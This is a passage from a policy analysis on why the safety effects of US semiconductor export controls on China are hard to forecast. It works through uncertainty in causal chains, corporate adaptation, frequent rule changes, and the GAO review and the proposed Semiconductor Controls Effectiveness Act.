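The analyst can be 99% sure that the first effect reduces leaks and 98% sure that the second increases them. The effects nearly cancel, leaving 2 fewer leaks a year, but their uncertainties combine to give a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The analyst can therefore be only about 64% sure that the net effect is a reduction.

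Better data would improve the prediction, but slowly. To be as sure about the sum as about the second effect, the analyst would have to cut both standard deviations from 4 to about 0.7. If the errors come from small samples, that would take 32 times as many observations.

The errors may also be correlated. If the analyst has underestimated how many hospitals use AI, both effects are larger than predicted, and because they have opposite signs, the errors partly cancel. If the correlation between the errors is −0.8, the probability of a net reduction rises to 79%.

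Comparing affected and unaffected hospitals would measure the net effect directly, without adding up the paths. But a control on a whole country's chip supply may leave few unaffected hospitals.

### Adaptation to the rule and to forecasts of it

Analysts usually estimate a link in a causal chain from past behaviour, but a new rule gives people reasons to behave differently. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic models in 1976. For instance, before the October 2022 export controls, an analyst could have counted the fast chips that Chinese developers were buying and assumed that a limit on chip speed would cut their purchases by that number. The count would have missed chips not yet designed. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that companies redesigned chips to perform slightly below the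 thresholds.

Some companies, by contrast, stopped dealing with customers they thought BIS might be worried about. Others told BIS or GAO that foreign firms were replacing American products in their supply chains. Such replacement would weaken later controls, because BIS's authority over foreign-made goods depends on the American technology used to make them. In a hypothetical case, a first rule covers 80% of foreign chipmaking machines, and toolmakers then replace enough American parts that a second rule would cover only 50%. An analyst who expects the second rule to cover 80% too would overestimate its coverage by 60%.

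People also respond to forecasts of a rule. BIS told GAO that it put its three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 into force before public comment ended, partly to prevent stockpiling. In September 2022, however, the National Security Advisor said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and BIS later described his remarks as a preview of the first rule, issued that October. A credible public prediction can also give companies advance warning. If forecasters agreed that BIS would tighten its limit on remote access next summer, Chinese developers might rent more computing power in the spring and train early. The tighter limit would then delay them less than an analyst had predicted.

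Secrecy protects a rule's direct effect but makes its indirect effects harder to predict. Companies complained that rules that took effect immediately gave them no chance to point out unintended consequences beforehand, and those consequences are mostly indirect.

Some adaptation is predictable. After the A800 and H800, anyone could expect chip designers to aim just below the next threshold. Some responses are also slow. A chip factory takes years to build, so an analyst can safely leave a new factory out of a six-month forecast.

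### Rules that change before their effects appear

Equipment exports from other countries took about eight months to respond strongly to the US controls. Between October 2022 and November 2026, the United States made six major changes to its chip policy, about one every eight months. The gaps ranged from about six weeks to more than a year, and the changes didn't all affect the same goods. But an analyst often had less than a year of data before the effects of one change mixed with those of the next.

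US policy on Nvidia's H200 chip shows how indirect effects can spoil a forecast. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the administration was preparing to allow sales to China, with 25% of the money going to the US government. A reasonable forecaster would have predicted more computing power for Chinese developers. China then reportedly blocked the chip, and by late 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The forecast would have been wrong even if the forecaster had understood perfectly what developers do with more chips.

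Other rules had little time to work. For example, BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies but then suspended the extension for a year, according to a notice to Congress reproduced by congress.wiki (2026).

The next changes may come from Congress. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills:

- The Chip Security Act would crack down on smuggling.
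- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The White House added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres.
- The Match Act would compel US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

The best measurement of any indirect effect on supply is the 66% rise in other countries' equipment exports to China. The Match Act would close that route, making the estimate a poor guide to the future even if it is accurate about the past. The AI Overwatch Act could overlap with the November 2026 rule before anyone has measured the rule's effects.

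In December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include all three in the annual defence bill, which Eastland says greatly increases their chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the momentum to a scandal at Nvidia that broke in late October, which a forecaster working in January could hardly have anticipated.

One remedy is to predict a rule's effect on the condition that the rule stays the same for, say, two years. That is the right way to state the prediction, but rules change so often that the condition will rarely hold, and few such predictions will ever be scored.

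### Missing outcomes and a single history

The worst harms are too rare for analysts to judge a control by counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1% each year and that a control halves it, which would be a great success. The chance of ten years with no attack would be about 90% without the control and 95% with it, so an analyst who saw ten such years would learn almost nothing about whether the control worked.

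More common harms are easier to count but hard to connect to a rule, partly because US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential. Outsiders don't normally learn who applied, how many chips they wanted or whom BIS refused. GAO reported that BIS had received 66 applications under a notification process it set up in October 2023 for certain chips, but without the names and quantities, outsiders can't match those applications to the models that developers later released.

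Even full records would describe only what happened under the rules. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar says the November rule will help protect America's lead in AI. He can credit the rule if the lead grows in 2027, or say the lead would have shrunk faster without it if the lead shrinks. A critic of the rule could also explain either result. The size of the lead can't settle the argument because nobody can observe what it would have been in 2027 if BIS had left remote access alone.

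### Where prediction still helps

Many decisions don't depend on knowing whether the net effect is good or bad, so officials can still do better than guessing.

An upper bound on a rule's effect is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose 200 leaks a year involve models from developers that a rule would affect. Even if the intermediate links are uncertain, the rule can't prevent more than 200 leaks a year by holding back those models. If spending the same money on hospital security would prevent 500, an official who wants to stop leaks can choose hospital security without a more precise prediction. The lag formula gives a real bound of this kind, a delay of a little over a month if Chinese developers lose all remote access. Anyone who predicts a delay of two years has to name another mechanism or dispute the formula's inputs. Such bounds limit the benefits better than the harms, because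 a rival's response could cause leaks through models that don't exist yet.

Officials can also rank two versions of a rule without knowing whether either is better than no rule. Suppose the first version has the earlier net effect of −2 ± 5.7 leaks, and the second adds a condition, such as a safety test before release, that changes leaks by a further −1 ± 0.4. Both versions share the large uncertainty, so it cancels when they are compared. The second version is better with a probability of about 99%, even though the first might well do more harm than good. This works only if the condition leaves everything else unchanged. If developers evade it by moving to a laxer data centre, the uncertainty no longer cancels.

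Early indicators help most when they measure the step where the paths diverge. In the same example, the 8 extra leaks happen because hospitals switch to a worse model. If a survey six months later finds only a quarter as much switching as expected, the analyst can scale that effect down from 8 ± 4 to 2 ± 1. The net effect becomes −8 ± 4.1, and the probability that the rule reduces leaks rises from 64% to 97%. A count of chip shipments would help much less, because both paths begin with the developer losing chips. Frequent policy changes are an advantage here, because officials who find a lot of switching can still amend the rule.

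Short chains largely avoid the first problem. With two links and a 95% chance of being right about each, an analyst gets the final direction right about 90% of the time. The 1990s encryption rules specified key length, so cryptographers could tell that exported products would be weak without modelling any company's response. But even a short chain can have a second path with the opposite effect. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models took effect within hours and cut off both attackers and defenders.

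The proposed BIS guidance on tests for weapons knowledge would be a better candidate for prediction, because it would directly affect who can take part in the tests. The main opposing risk, that an expert passes on controlled information, is probably small if the laboratory screens its staff. An analyst could predict the effect on testing with some confidence, but not how many attacks the better tests would prevent.

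### The GAO review and the effectiveness bill

The government holds much of the evidence that outsiders lack, so an official evaluation could fill some of the gaps. GAO's auditors examined how BIS developed and applied the three main rules and how companies tried to comply, but wrote that they "did not assess effectiveness". They spoke to officials from seven departments, four chip companies, an outside lawyer and two industry associations, and analysed 145 public comments. They sorted companies' difficulties into ten kinds, including unclear wording, compliance costs and lost business.

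The review is therefore good evidence about how companies adapted, but not about whether the rules denied China the computing power they targeted. The summary page, GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), announced two further reports, neither of them about safety. One was to cover enforcement and work with foreign partners, and the other was to cover BIS's processes and resources.

A bill introduced in April 2026 asks the question that the auditors left out. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8287, the State Department's intelligence bureau would have 360 days to report on every US control on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. It would work with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence and publish an unclassified version. The bill calls for numbers wherever practicable. Most of its required metrics concern the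 early steps of the causal chain:

| What the report must assess for each control | Nearest step in the causal chain |
|---|---|
| China's ability to develop, make and acquire advanced chips | Supply |
| The Chinese chip industry's revenue and market share | Supply |
| American companies' revenue and market share, and who gained any sales they lost | Supply |
| Whether comparable goods from elsewhere undermined the control | Supply |
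| China's AI capabilities, including computing capacity and model usage | Supply, models and use |
| China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities | Use |
| America's long-term technology leadership | None directly |
| Whether the control achieves its stated national security objective | Depends on the objective |

None of the metrics measures a safety outcome. Military and surveillance capabilities come closest, since they bear on misuse, but no metric covers accidents, insecure software or loss of control. The bureau would have to consult government agencies, chip companies and outside researchers. It could choose researchers who study AI safety, but the bill doesn't require that, and it doesn't require the bureau to consult hospitals or security teams.

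The report would still be valuable. Officials with access to licence files and intelligence could estimate how much computing power Chinese developers lost, which outsiders can't do well. They would find it harder to estimate a separate effect for each control, as the bill requires, because the controls overlap. The bill also doesn't require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In *Stanton led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously*, a statement from his office, Rep. Greg Stanton, the bill's Democratic sponsor, notes that China's drive for self-reliance has accelerated since 2022, but this is only a before-and-after comparison. Stanton also says no assessment is possible without the chip industry's input. The industry knows its Chinese customers, but it loses sales under the controls.

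Another bill would commission a report on China's AI capabilities. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 47–0 in January, according to Roll Call. The report could provide evidence about models, but it might not measure how much the controls limited those capabilities.

The same committee approved H.R. 8287 by 43 to 0 on 22 April, after adopting one amendment from Stanton and rejecting another by 19 to 25, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). At the same meeting, without waiting for the study, it approved 21 other measures, most of them about export controls, including new restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

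The bill has apparently gone no further. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee's approval as the last action. In June Stanton tried to attach the same reporting requirement to the defence bill, again without a safety metric, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). But the House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments for floor debate, *H.R. 8800*, doesn't include Stanton's, which suggests that it didn't reach the floor. H.R. 8287 isn't among the three export-control bills that Eastland named in December as cleared for the final package. If Congress doesn't pass the requirement before the new session opens on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it.
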